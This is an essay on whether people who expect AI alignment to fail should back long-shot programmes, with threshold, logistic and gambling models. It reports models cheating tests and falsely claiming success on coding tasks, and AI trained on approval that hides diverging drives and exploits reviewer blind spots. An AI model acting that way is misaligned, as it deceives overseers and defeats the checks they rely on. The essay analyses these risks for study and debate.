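# Long-Shot Research Programmes Among People Who Expect AI Alignment to Fail

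## Who expects mainstream alignment to fail, and what they propose instead

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people want them to. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) quotes a 2024 definition by Ngo and colleagues, which contrasts goals that match "human values or interests" with "unintended and undesirable goals." For today's chatbots, alignment mostly means training a model on people's ratings of its answers until it is reasonably helpful, honest and harmless.

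Superhuman AI is harder to align. Such systems would outdo every human at almost every mental task, including science, planning and designing new AI. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "superalignment," or aligning such systems with human values and intentions, as a prominent long-term challenge.

Some researchers are close to certain that mainstream research will not solve AI alignment in time. Several of them back programmes that will probably fail too, such as copying human brains into software, because those programmes would change the outcome if they worked.

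### The usual work

Most alignment research is incremental empirical work, meaning that it improves the training, testing, interpretation or monitoring of existing models step by step. Some teams write tests for dishonesty or attack a model on purpose to find out what makes it misbehave ("red teaming"). Others look inside a model for signs of what it is computing, or use a cheap model to monitor the output of an expensive one. Developers use each result to build and check the next model.

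One plan for reaching superhuman AI relies on AI to do much of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it. Human researchers and the current generation of AI agents work together to align the next generation. They then produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the new agents help align their own successors, and the humans hand over a little more of the research each time. The hope is that each step is small enough for the agents to manage.

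### Why some expect it to fail

The best-known recent statement of the pessimistic view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Soares is its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die.

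Their argument starts from how developers make these systems. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes a model as beginning with billions of random numbers, which an automated process repeatedly adjusts to give better outputs. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, or can predict from the numbers what the system will do in an unfamiliar situation. Training also shapes drives only indirectly. Evolution favoured humans who sought out energy-rich food, but the result was a creature that likes sweetness and eventually invented sucralose, which has no nutritional value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from an AI that developers train on human approval. In their view, it would behave well during training, but its actual drives would diverge from human welfare once it had more power over its surroundings than it had in training.

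*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) objects to the evolutionary comparison on the obvious ground that no engineer was there to pause natural selection, run tests and make changes, whereas AI companies can do all of this with their models. This is a defence of incremental empirical work, and a good one as long as the tests measure what the testers think they measure.

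Some people who do not share the pessimists' conclusion support them on this point. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to use stand-ins, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much weight to give the results. Human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong. Training adds to the problem, because a system that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Current models already show milder versions of this problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch most errors of this sort fairly easily, but the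 worry is that they will not be able to once the work becomes too complex for them to follow.

In most sciences, a mistake like that comes out eventually, when later experiments fail. Pessimists think alignment does not allow this, at least not when it matters. Soares says on the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025) that there are no retries. He and Yudkowsky compare the problem to launching a space probe, whose defects may show up only once it is too far away to repair. They think an AI weak enough to test safely differs in kind from one strong enough to kill everyone, so success with the weak one proves little about the strong one.

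Kraus objects that the book never explains why the break between earlier and later AI systems should be so sharp. If capabilities rise gradually, methods that worked on one generation might work on the next with modest changes. That criticism seems fair, but it applies less to Bowkis and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. They argue that an over-optimistic safety assessment could be enough to lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error. But they do not conclude that the work is hopeless, and they call for more incremental empirical work on better ways to train AI on tasks that humans cannot check well.

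Time is another concern, because several companies say openly that they intend to build superintelligence, and AI that speeds up AI research could bring it sooner. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, also fears a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on dates than many others do. They insist that superintelligence will come at some point if nobody stops it, but spend little of their book on when.

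### How sure they are

From here on, "near-certain pessimism" means being roughly 90% or more confident that alignment work on its present course will not prevent catastrophe from superhuman AI. Few public figures have stated a probability that high.

Yudkowsky expects mainstream alignment to fail. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a September 2025 New York Times profile, opens with him telling the journalist Kevin Roose that there was a 99.5% chance AI was going to kill him. By a later conversation with Roose, Yudkowsky had lost patience with such estimates, saying, "Stop making up these numbers." Soares put the probability of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), which relays an August report in The Times. In May 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, calculated a 90% probability that a highly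 advanced AI would pose an existential threat. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a copy of a Guardian article, compares his calculation to the one physicists made before the first nuclear test to check that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

Other prominent people give much lower figures. Axios lists Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, at 10% to 20% for extinction, and Elon Musk at up to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." Evan Hubinger, head of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

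Some of these forecasts are conditional. Soares's figure is conditional on the world staying on its current path, and Tegmark's on somebody building the system. Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if superintelligence comes without more robust alignment. Hubinger's figure, by contrast, is an unconditional forecast covering ten years. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if superintelligence arrives soon could still give a modest overall figure because they expect delay or a ban.

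The two camps also agree more about the current state of alignment research than their percentages suggest. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* quotes Hubinger as writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," and Soares would agree. People at 10% and people at 95% differ mostly on whether they expect ordinary research to produce a plan before it is needed. Nobody has settled that question, and Kraus is probably right that nobody knows enough to justify 99.5%. Someone can still hold that belief, though, and the practical question is what they should do about it.

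### What they back instead

A long shot here is a research programme that will probably fail but would greatly raise the chance of survival if it succeeded. Pessimists repeatedly bring up four of them.

Two proposals call for a different kind of AI. Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, aims to build systems that are made of understood parts, reason as humans do and stay within human-level limits. Its main backer is Connor Leahy, head of the alignment company Conjecture, who discussed it on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). Provable safety would use mathematical proof to guarantee a system's behaviour, relative to a model of the world and a formal specification of what counts as safe. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2023.

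Whole brain emulation (WBE) and human intelligence amplification (HIA) aim instead to produce better problem-solvers. WBE, often called uploading, means running a working copy of a particular brain as software. Yudkowsky and Soares have both favoured it as a way to get people capable of solving alignment. HIA means raising human cognitive ability by biological or technical means. Its most persistent advocate is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT. His *New cause area* (2026) argues for more money for reprogenetics, technology that lets parents choose among or change the genes of their future children. He wrote *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) after several people asked him whether smarter humans would simply build dangerous AI faster.

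Yudkowsky and Soares also support human enhancement. On their book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* argues that alignment may be too hard for even the best human scientists, and that an AI smart enough to solve it for them would already be smart enough to be dangerous. It concludes that the remaining option is to make humans smarter. The site's reading list, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, covers methods from embryo selection to editing genes in the adult brain.

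Yudkowsky and Soares put an international treaty ahead of any research programme. Under it, governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, they would close even Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI executive Ilya Sutskever founded. MIRI has moved its main effort from research to policy and communication. The online statement *The Problem* likewise calls on governments to halt development, and Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Roose sees essentially no chance of a treaty working, which would make a halt a long shot too.

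People can also support both a halt to AI development and a long-shot research programme. Genetically enhanced children would take about two decades to grow up, so anyone who backs reprogenetics as an answer to AI has a strong reason to want AI slowed down. Some people who take the danger seriously continue to do incremental work. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives." Hubinger, who was leading Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him about the danger.

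### Odds, averages and spread

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 2% probability of surviving superhuman AI, and a funder can pay for one of two projects. The incremental project would reliably raise that probability to 3%. The long shot has a 5% chance of raising it to 42% and otherwise changes nothing.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If the probability of survival is 2%, the odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, they are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. How much an extra bit raises the probability depends on the starting point. It raises a 50% chance to about 67%, but a 2% chance only to about 3.9%.

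Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For the incremental project it is simply 3%. For the long shot it is

0.05 × 42% + 0.95 × 2% = 4%.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the expected value. The incremental project's variance is zero. The long shot's variance is 0.05 × 38² + 0.95 × 2² = 76 squared percentage points, which gives a standard deviation of nearly 9 points around an average of 4.

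On these figures, the funder should choose the long shot only because its average is higher. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives has no reason to prefer a gamble that averages 4% to a guaranteed 4%. Variance-seeking, which means preferring a wider spread even when the average is somewhat lower, needs a further argument.

The result is also sensitive to the estimates. If the long shot's chance of success were 2.5% instead of 5%, the two projects would tie, and below that the incremental one would win. Nobody can estimate brain emulation's chance of success precisely enough to tell 5% from 2%. If a failed attempt also did some damage, cutting the chance of survival from 2% to 1%, the long shot's average would drop from 4% to 3.05%, leaving it almost no advantage even at 5%.

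Being nearly sure that mainstream alignment work will fail is not by itself a reason to back a long shot. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50%, an incremental project would add one percentage point, and a long shot has a 5% chance of adding forty. The long shot adds two points on average, so it is better by one point, and the margin is the same if the starting chance is much lower. Pessimism changes the comparison only if it changes how much each project can add or how likely it is to do so.

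## The case for long shots when only crossing a threshold counts

Pessimists do have an argument that depends on the starting point. They measure research by how much progress it makes on alignment, and assume that progress counts for nothing unless it reaches a certain level before superhuman AI arrives. This is a threshold payoff, meaning that falling just short is no better than falling far short. Under such a payoff, somebody who cares only about survival can have good reason to choose a programme with lower average progress but a wider spread of possible results.

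### The threshold model

Suppose alignment progress is measured on a scale where 0 is the field's present state. A programme reaches level X by the deadline and succeeds if X is at least T, the level that survival requires. Suppose also that X follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation (spread) s.

Subtracting m from X and dividing by s gives a standard normal variable, which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If Φ(z) is the probability that such a variable falls below z, the programme's chance of success is

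P = 1 − Φ((T − m)/s) = Φ((m − T)/s).

The two forms are equal because the bell curve is symmetrical. To find out what extra spread does, hold m fixed and differentiate with respect to s:

dP/ds = φ((m − T)/s) × (T − m)/s².

Here φ is the height of the bell curve, which is always positive, so the sign depends only on T − m. Extra spread raises the chance of success when the mean is below the threshold and lowers it when the mean is above. Biologists use the same model for a small bird that must store enough energy by dusk to survive a winter night. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) derives it this way, with the bird's energy reserve in place of X.

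Suppose survival requires T = 3. Incremental work has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, which puts its mean four spreads below the threshold, so it succeeds about 0.003% of the time. A long shot has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 1, which puts its mean two and a half spreads below the threshold, so it succeeds about 0.6% of the time. The long shot makes half as much progress on average but is nearly 200 times as likely to work. The two programmes would be equally likely to succeed if the long shot's mean fell to −1, at which point it would typically leave the field worse off than it is today.

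Now suppose that alignment is easier, or there is more time, so that the means are 3.5 and 3.0. The spreads are unchanged, and the incremental programme is still half a unit ahead on average. It now succeeds 84% of the time and the long shot 50%. Two people could therefore agree on how the programmes compare and still back different ones, because they disagree about how far away the threshold is.

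Few funders can swap one entire programme for another, though. Most of them add a small project to whatever everyone else is doing. If the project's results are independent of the rest, its average contribution, a, adds to m, and its variance, v, adds to s². For a small project, the gain in the chance of success is then proportional to

a + v × (T − m)/(2s²).

The fraction gives the amount of average progress that one unit of variance is worth. Lim and colleagues report that Caraco and Lima published the same expression for foraging animals in 1985. With the incremental programme as the background, the fraction is 2/(2 × 0.25) = 4. A project that reliably adds 0.02 units of progress scores 0.02. One that is equally likely to add 0.1 or take away 0.1 contributes nothing on average, but its variance of 0.01 gives it a score of 0.04, twice as much. Above the threshold the fraction is negative,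 and a funder should give up some average progress to reduce variance.

The case for long shots is weaker for people who are extremely pessimistic. Lim and colleagues point out that the benefit of spread shrinks as the mean falls further below the threshold. A programme with a spread of 1 succeeds 46% of the time if its mean is 0.1 short, 16% if it is 1 short, 0.6% if it is 2.5 short and 0.003% if it is 4 short. A programme with no spread would fail in all four cases, so the spread accounts for the whole chance of success. When the mean is far below the threshold, a long shot may be hundreds of times more likely to succeed than the alternative and still add only a fraction of a percentage point. Raising the chance of human survival by half a percentage point is obviously worthwhile, but small errors in the model could easily cancel that gain.

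### The logistic curve

A real threshold is probably less sharp than this. A smoother version of the argument uses the logistic success curve, the S-shaped curve that relates log odds to probability. With natural logarithms, where each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, its formula is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where x is the log odds of survival.

The name comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue between a security expert and an investor in a badly run drone company. The investor hopes that some good advice could raise the company's chance of building a secure product from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that effort multiplies odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the company are a million to one, excellent advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which is still effectively 0%. The same fivefold improvement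 would take a company that started at 15% to about 47%.

That is an argument against small improvements to a hopeless project. The argument for gambling also depends on the curve's shape. Its slope is p(1 − p), and its second derivative is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below 50% and negative when p is above. The curve is therefore convex (it bends upwards) in its lower half, where a step up gains more probability than an equal step down loses. In the upper half it is concave, and the reverse is true.

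At log odds of −5, the chance of survival is 0.7%. Suppose a programme is equally likely to raise the log odds by 2, which would increase that chance to 4.7%, or lower them by 2, which would reduce it to 0.1%. The average is 2.4%, more than three times the starting chance. At log odds of +2, where the chance of survival starts at 88%, the same gamble leads to either 98% or 50%, for an average of 74%.

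The gamble at the bottom can be worth taking even when it is more likely to go down than up. Starting from 0.7%, it breaks even if the chance of going up is about one in eight, compared with about 79% when starting from 88%. This is probably the best case for backing programmes that their own supporters expect to fail.

This still compares the gamble only with doing nothing. Incremental work that was certain to raise the log odds of survival by 1.3, multiplying the odds by almost four, would also lift the chance of survival from 0.7% to 2.4%. It would therefore do as well as the gamble, but pessimists doubt that any such work exists. The security expert in MIRI's dialogue has the same doubt about the drone company, but she does not recommend a gamble inside it. She suggests that the investor try to get a different company started, with somebody in charge who understands security.

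Convexity also matters only to someone trying to maximise the probability of survival. According to the post *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky's stated aim is to maximise the log odds, and on that measure an even chance of gaining or losing 2 has an expected gain of zero.

### Bold play

Gamblers face the same problem when they need a particular sum and anything less is useless to them. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out the theory in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, and Siegrist goes through the simplest case in an article of the same title.

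Suppose a gambler has $25 and needs $100. The only game available is betting on red at an American roulette wheel, which pays even money and wins on 18 of the 38 pockets, or 47.4% of the time. She could stake everything she has, and then stake everything again if she wins. That works if she wins twice in a row, which has a probability of 0.474², or about 22%. Alternatively, she could bet $1 at a time until she either has $100 or is broke. If p is her chance of winning a single bet and q = 1 − p, her chance of reaching $100 this way is

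((q/p)²⁵ − 1)/((q/p)¹⁰⁰ − 1),

which comes to about 0.03%.

The difference is so large because she loses an average of 5.3 cents on every dollar she stakes. She will finish with either $100 or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final sum divided by 100. If she plays boldly, she stakes $25 and then another $50 if she wins, or about $49 on average. She loses about $2.56 of that on average, which leaves her with $22.44. If she plays timidly, she makes about 474 bets on average and loses nearly $24.97 of her $25.

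If the odds favour the gambler, each dollar she stakes earns money on average, so she should stake as many as she can in total before the game ends. The table compares three ways of betting in each of three games: the American wheel, a fair game, and a wheel where the gambler wins on 20 of the 38 pockets, which gives her the casino's usual advantage.

| How she bets | Wins 18 in 38 | Wins half the time | Wins 20 in 38 |
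|---|---|---|---|
| $1 at a time | 0.03% | 25% | 93% |
| $5 at a time | 10% | 25% | 47% |
| Everything, twice | 22% | 25% | 28% |

Siegrist gives proofs that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are even or worse, and that none beats timid play when they are even or better and there is a minimum bet. In *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, Dubins (1998) extended the second result to games whose odds change with the gambler's fortune. Timid play is still optimal as long as her chance of winning a bet never drops below a half.

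Bold play is less reckless than it sounds, because the gambler never stakes more than she needs to reach the target. With $75, she would bet only $25. Other strategies are also optimal. With $30, she could stake $20 to try for $50, keeping $10 in case she loses. Siegrist shows that if she continues in the right way from there, her chance of reaching $100 is exactly the same as if she had staked the whole $30.

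Under the step-by-step plan for aligning AI, each generation of systems helps to align the next. A pessimist sees this as a long series of small bets at bad odds, because each of the many handovers carries some chance of an undetected error. Someone who thinks each generation leaves researchers better equipped for the next would say the odds are good, in which case small steps are the right strategy. Dubins and Savage's theory doesn't show which of them is right about the odds.

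Real research also differs from the casino in ways that affect the result. The gambler has unlimited time and a fixed target, whereas the level of safety that AI requires may rise as systems become more capable. Chen (2012) considers a gambler whose target rises with inflation, and reports a proof that bold play is still optimal for even-money bets at unfavourable odds. A limit on the size of bets weakens the case for bold play more. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play stays optimal if the limit is a half, a third or a similar simple fraction of the target, but may not be for other limits. Alignment funders face limits too, because only so many people know how to map a brain or write a formal proof about software, and beyond some point extra money would not buy more of their work.

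### Failing firms

The start-up investor Paul Graham (2015) asks young companies whether they are "default alive" or "default dead." A company is default dead if it will run out of money before it makes a profit, assuming its expenses stay constant and it keeps growing at its recent rate. He finds that half the founders he talks to don't know. The usual advice to a default-dead company is to try something drastic, because carrying on as before means certain failure. According to a story often told about FedEx, its founder once took the firm's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won enough at blackjack to cover a $24,000 fuel bill, but few business stories are about founders who tried this and lost.

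Economists have a more formal version of this argument. The shareholders of a heavily indebted company keep the profits if a risky project succeeds, but if it fails they can lose only what they put in, and the lenders bear the rest of the loss. Shareholders therefore ought to favour risk when the company is close to bankruptcy.

Managers mostly seem to do the opposite. Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, studied 184 oil and gas companies, which have to report separately what they spend on exploring for new reserves and on developing known ones. Exploration is far riskier, since 26% of exploratory wells were unsuccessful, compared with 4% of development wells. When a company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, the share of its investment going to high-risk projects was about a fifth lower. Companies also cut back on risk in the years before bankruptcy. The cuts were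 largest among companies with bank loans, short-term debt and strict loan conditions, which suggests that lenders were a large part of the reason.

Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, found much the same for American banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. Distressed banks shrank their lending, cut dividends and raised new capital. But by the paper's estimates, only about a fifth of these banks would fail within three years. Most were on course to survive, and the threshold model also recommends caution for banks in that position, so the finding is weaker evidence against the model than it looks.

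*In the Path of the Storm* reports that moderately distressed companies moved into riskier lines of business after a hurricane struck, at their creditors' expense, while more distressed companies moved, if anything, into safer ones. If desperation alone made people gamble, the most distressed companies should have gambled most. This finding is harder to explain away, because diminishing returns to a wider spread of outcomes could explain why those companies had little reason to gamble, but not why they would become more cautious.

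This does not refute the mathematics, since managers may be making a mistake or protecting their own reputations. But it suggests that the conditions that make gambling rational are less common in business than the analogy implies.

### Hungry birds and people short of money

The evidence from animals is more favourable at first sight. Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested four small North American songbirds in 84 experiments. Each bird chose repeatedly between two dishes of millet seed. One dish always held the same number of seeds, such as two. The other held the same number on average but was equally likely to hold more or fewer, such as four or none.

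Caraco varied how hungry the birds were. A junco in these conditions needed about 765 seeds a day to keep its weight steady. After a short period without food, followed by a feeding rate that more than covered their needs, the birds significantly preferred the constant dish in 26 of 34 experiments and the variable dish in two. After four hours without food, followed by a feeding rate too low to make up the loss, they preferred the variable dish in 19 of 20 experiments. When food roughly matched their needs, they showed no significant preference in 16 of 30 experiments. These results closely match what the threshold model predicts.

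Gambling probably could not have saved the hungry birds, however. They needed about 600 seeds but, at 60 an hour for the rest of the day, could expect only about 270. Small, independent gambles tend to average out over a long run, so even an unusually lucky bird would have ended up far short. The experiment is good evidence that juncos switch to the riskier option when food is scarce, which may well be a useful habit in the wild, but it doesn't show that the switch works when the shortfall is this large.

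Caraco also reports a reviewer's suggestion that an animal living where food is always scarce might do better to cut its energy needs and keep avoiding risk. The equivalent for AI would be to make the target easier to reach, for instance through the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, which would delay the most dangerous systems.

Later results on animals have been mixed. Lim and colleagues cite two reviews that found only weak experimental support for the rule that hungry animals should gamble. They note that the experiments that failed to support it tended to involve larger species, which can survive one bad day. Those animals had no real threshold to cross, or at least none that the experiments could bring them near.

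The model may apply to people too. De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025), in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, assume that the value of money follows a logistic curve around the level of basic needs, plus a small steady gain above it. People just above that level should then avoid risk, and people below it should take more. The researchers surveyed 472 adults in France and Britain every month for up to a year and asked them to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and various guaranteed sums. As people felt less secure, they took less risk at first and then more, as the model predicts. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers replaced this sense of security with income relative to housing and energy costs. The gambles were hypothetical, so I would not put much weight on this study alone, although laboratory games with an artificial threshold have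 given similar results.

### What the argument needs

The argument for long shots in AI alignment depends on its own premises, whatever is true of birds and banks. The first premise is that there is a real threshold. If partly successful alignment work made a disaster less severe, or gave researchers more time, progress below T would have some value and the average would matter again. Yudkowsky and Soares think that there are no retries, which comes close to saying that such progress has no value. Those who expect AI to improve gradually tend to think that people will survive near misses and learn from them.

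Pessimists also need to know roughly where the threshold is, which is a stronger requirement than it appears. Suppose that T is itself uncertain, and normally distributed around 3 with a spread of t. Its uncertainty then adds to the spread of every programme, and the chance of success becomes

P = Φ((m − 3)/√(s² + t²)).

With t = 1, the incremental programme from the earlier example succeeds 3.7% of the time and the long shot 3.9%. With t = 2, the incremental programme is ahead, at 17% to 13%. Someone who gives incremental work a 3.7% chance is still almost certain it will fail, but the long shot's 200-fold advantage is nearly gone. When most of the uncertainty is about how hard alignment is, incremental work might succeed because the problem turns out to be easy, so a long shot helps much less. The argument that long shots have a very large advantage therefore requires confidence that alignment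 is hard, not just a low overall estimate of survival.

More variance improves the odds of crossing the threshold only if the mean is below it. In the normal model, this holds for people who are nearly certain of failure, because a chance of success below 10% puts the mean more than 1.28 standard deviations below the threshold. People who give incremental work better than even odds should want less variance, and they would be right to object if pessimists tried to add some.

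The case for long shots also depends on all failures being equally bad. In the threshold model, missing by 4 units is no worse than missing by 1, so the long shot's bad outcomes don't count against it. This no longer holds if a failed programme speeds up dangerous AI or damages other work that might have succeeded.

Finally, the long shot needs a real probability of ending above the threshold. This premise is easy to miss with a bell curve, whose tail never reaches zero, so enough spread always gives some chance of success. Real programmes can have a ceiling. A programme that is equally likely to end at 0 or 2 has the same mean as the incremental programme, 1, and twice the spread, but it can never succeed when T = 3. Another programme has a 2% chance of reaching 4 and otherwise achieves nothing. Its mean is only 0.08 and its spread is 0.56, but it is more likely to succeed than any of the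 programmes in the original example.

"Variance-seeking" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what the argument supports. The funder should look for proposals that have some chance of exceeding the threshold T, and variance is useful only when it adds to that chance. A proposal can look like a high-variance bet because it is strange, neglected and controversial among experts, yet have no chance of making superhuman AI safe.

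## The reply that pessimism does not license betting on a favoured scheme

Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anybody in the field, but he has warned other pessimists against staking everything on a scheme they happen to like. He gave the warning in an essay on the online forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. The essay suggested that, since survival looked out of reach, people should stop aiming for it and try to help humanity "die with dignity."

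Yudkowsky gave "death with dignity" a technical meaning, though the phrase sounds like resignation. He measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, however low the odds were at first. People lose heart when their best efforts take the chance of survival from 0% to 0%, and he wanted to give them a goal they could reach. *MIRI's “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* explains why he changed the goal rather than people's beliefs. Someone who decides the chances are good after all will infer other false things from that belief and make bad decisions. Replacing the goal "survive" with "improve the odds of surviving" distorts decisions less.

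Some readers took the essay for an April Fool's joke. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI later clarified, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the only jokes were the title, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, and a closing exchange in which Yudkowsky pretends to reassure a reader that he didn't mean any of it. The rest was his honest opinion, though "0%" was a figure of speech. Not everyone at MIRI shared that opinion. Five of its researchers, surveyed about a year earlier, put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

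### "We are dead anyway unless it works"

Much of the essay consists of answers to an imagined questioner, who at one point has a clever scheme for saving the world but knows of strong arguments that it can't work. He reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone will die whatever he does, so he proposes to act as if they are wrong. He also argues, in terms of expected value, that all the value lies in the possible worlds where his scheme is feasible, so only those worlds are worth planning for.

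Yudkowsky's main objection is that if humanity survives, it will probably be because something nobody predicted made the problem easier and some people were in a position to take advantage. They would have got into that position by working on the situation they believed they were really in. Someone who had instead worked on a scheme that needed one particular miracle would probably have prepared for the wrong one.

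In a September 2021 discussion that MIRI published, Yudkowsky gave an example of what being in position might mean. He wanted to be able to run sizeable machine-learning projects with a few vetted people who would not publish their results. Even a lucky breakthrough in alignment would take time to turn into a safe system, and if the intermediate work leaked, someone else could build a dangerous one within months. Such a team would therefore plausibly be necessary whatever the breakthrough was. He did not know how to set one up. When the researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether the chance of a "miracle" saving humanity was above or below 10%, he said below, largely because people seemed so unprepared to use one.

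To illustrate the argument, suppose there are 20 possible lucky breaks, each with a 0.5% chance, and at most one of them will happen. A scheme designed for one break would lead to survival 60% of the time if that break happened, which adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of survival. A general preparation that works after any of the 20 breaks, but only 10% of the time, adds one percentage point. The scheme would add more only if the general preparation were useful for fewer than six of the breaks.

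The argument depends on there being many possible lucky breaks, and on one kind of preparation suiting a good share of them. Yudkowsky himself gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks surprises usually make a hard problem harder, just as a rocket whose designers have misunderstood rocketry tends to explode early rather than fly perfectly on half the fuel. Preparing for unspecified good luck is therefore close to a long shot itself.

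### One assumption after another

Yudkowsky also doubts that people stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they can tell themselves that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. If the assumptions are independent and each has a 10% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 1% for two and 0.1% for three. By then the person is planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one, and probably hasn't kept count of the assumptions. Yudkowsky writes that if expected value ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could do it only once.

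In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), Raemon, a LessWrong writer who runs workshops on planning, describes something very similar happening in a puzzle game. Players of Baba Is You normally learn how a level works by moving things around. Raemon asked three junior alignment researchers, one at a time, to write a complete plan before making a move and to put a probability on each step. Each concluded that the level was impossible unless some doubtful guess about it was true, then rated that guess about 70% likely. When the plan failed, they did the same with a second guess and then a third, still at about 70%, though one of them came down to 60%. All nine guesses were wrong, which would have had about a 1 in 40,000 chance of happening if the stated probabilities had been accurate and the guesses independent.

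Three people playing a deliberately counterintuitive game are weak evidence about how researchers choose projects. A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One of them wrote a correct plan on the first attempt, and another failed but had given their plan suitably low odds.

The junior researchers did have an excuse that somebody planning for superhuman AI lacks. A designer had made every level solvable, so ruling out the other solutions they could think of was some evidence for the one that remained. Nobody has ensured that alignment has a solution people can find in time, so the fact that nothing else seems to work is no reason to think that a particular scheme will.

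Dmitry Vaintrob has criticised some of the discussion that followed. He thinks the more obvious lesson is to avoid having to solve a complicated problem at the first attempt, if possible. For AI, that would mean favouring measures that gain time, such as a treaty, over both long shots and incremental work.

### Odds that shrink

Even an honest estimate of a scheme's chances may be far too high. Yudkowsky expects alignment to resemble rocketry and computer security, where things go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw. He expects it to be worse, because nobody can fully test a system before it faces the forces that might break it. In such "Murphy-cursed" fields, he says, a scheme that seems certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has a 0% chance.

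Those two figures are roughly consistent if the discount applies to the odds. If it simply halved the probability, the 40% scheme would be left at 20%. Suppose "totally certain" means 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. Reducing that to an even chance divides the odds by 99. The 40% scheme starts at odds of 2 to 3, and dividing those by 99 gives 2 to 297, or a probability of about 0.7%.

For a long shot, the difference between 0.7% and 0% matters a great deal, because if success would make survival likely, a 0.7% chance may be worth more than any alternative. Yudkowsky gives no data to support such a steep discount, and people who have already allowed for unforeseen trouble should not apply it again. The discount also applies to incremental work. If supporters of a project to improve the monitoring of AI models gave it a 40% chance of keeping superhuman AI under control, the same discount would apply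 to their estimate.

His remaining objection is that desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them are used to dismissing counterarguments on the grounds that everyone is doomed anyway. Even a harmless scheme takes money and people from work that might have prepared for an unforeseen opportunity. Violence is the extreme case. Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that it would not achieve its aim, since shutting down one company or data centre would not change the overall course of AI development.

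### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, wrote *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* in reply. For the sake of argument, he accepted that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log odds of survival. He also agreed with the warnings about self-deception and reckless plans, and thought he and Yudkowsky recommended the same strategy. But he objected that the slogan made people want to give up. It reminded him of a terminally ill patient. A leading alignment researcher had also told him that hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had damaged their motivation.

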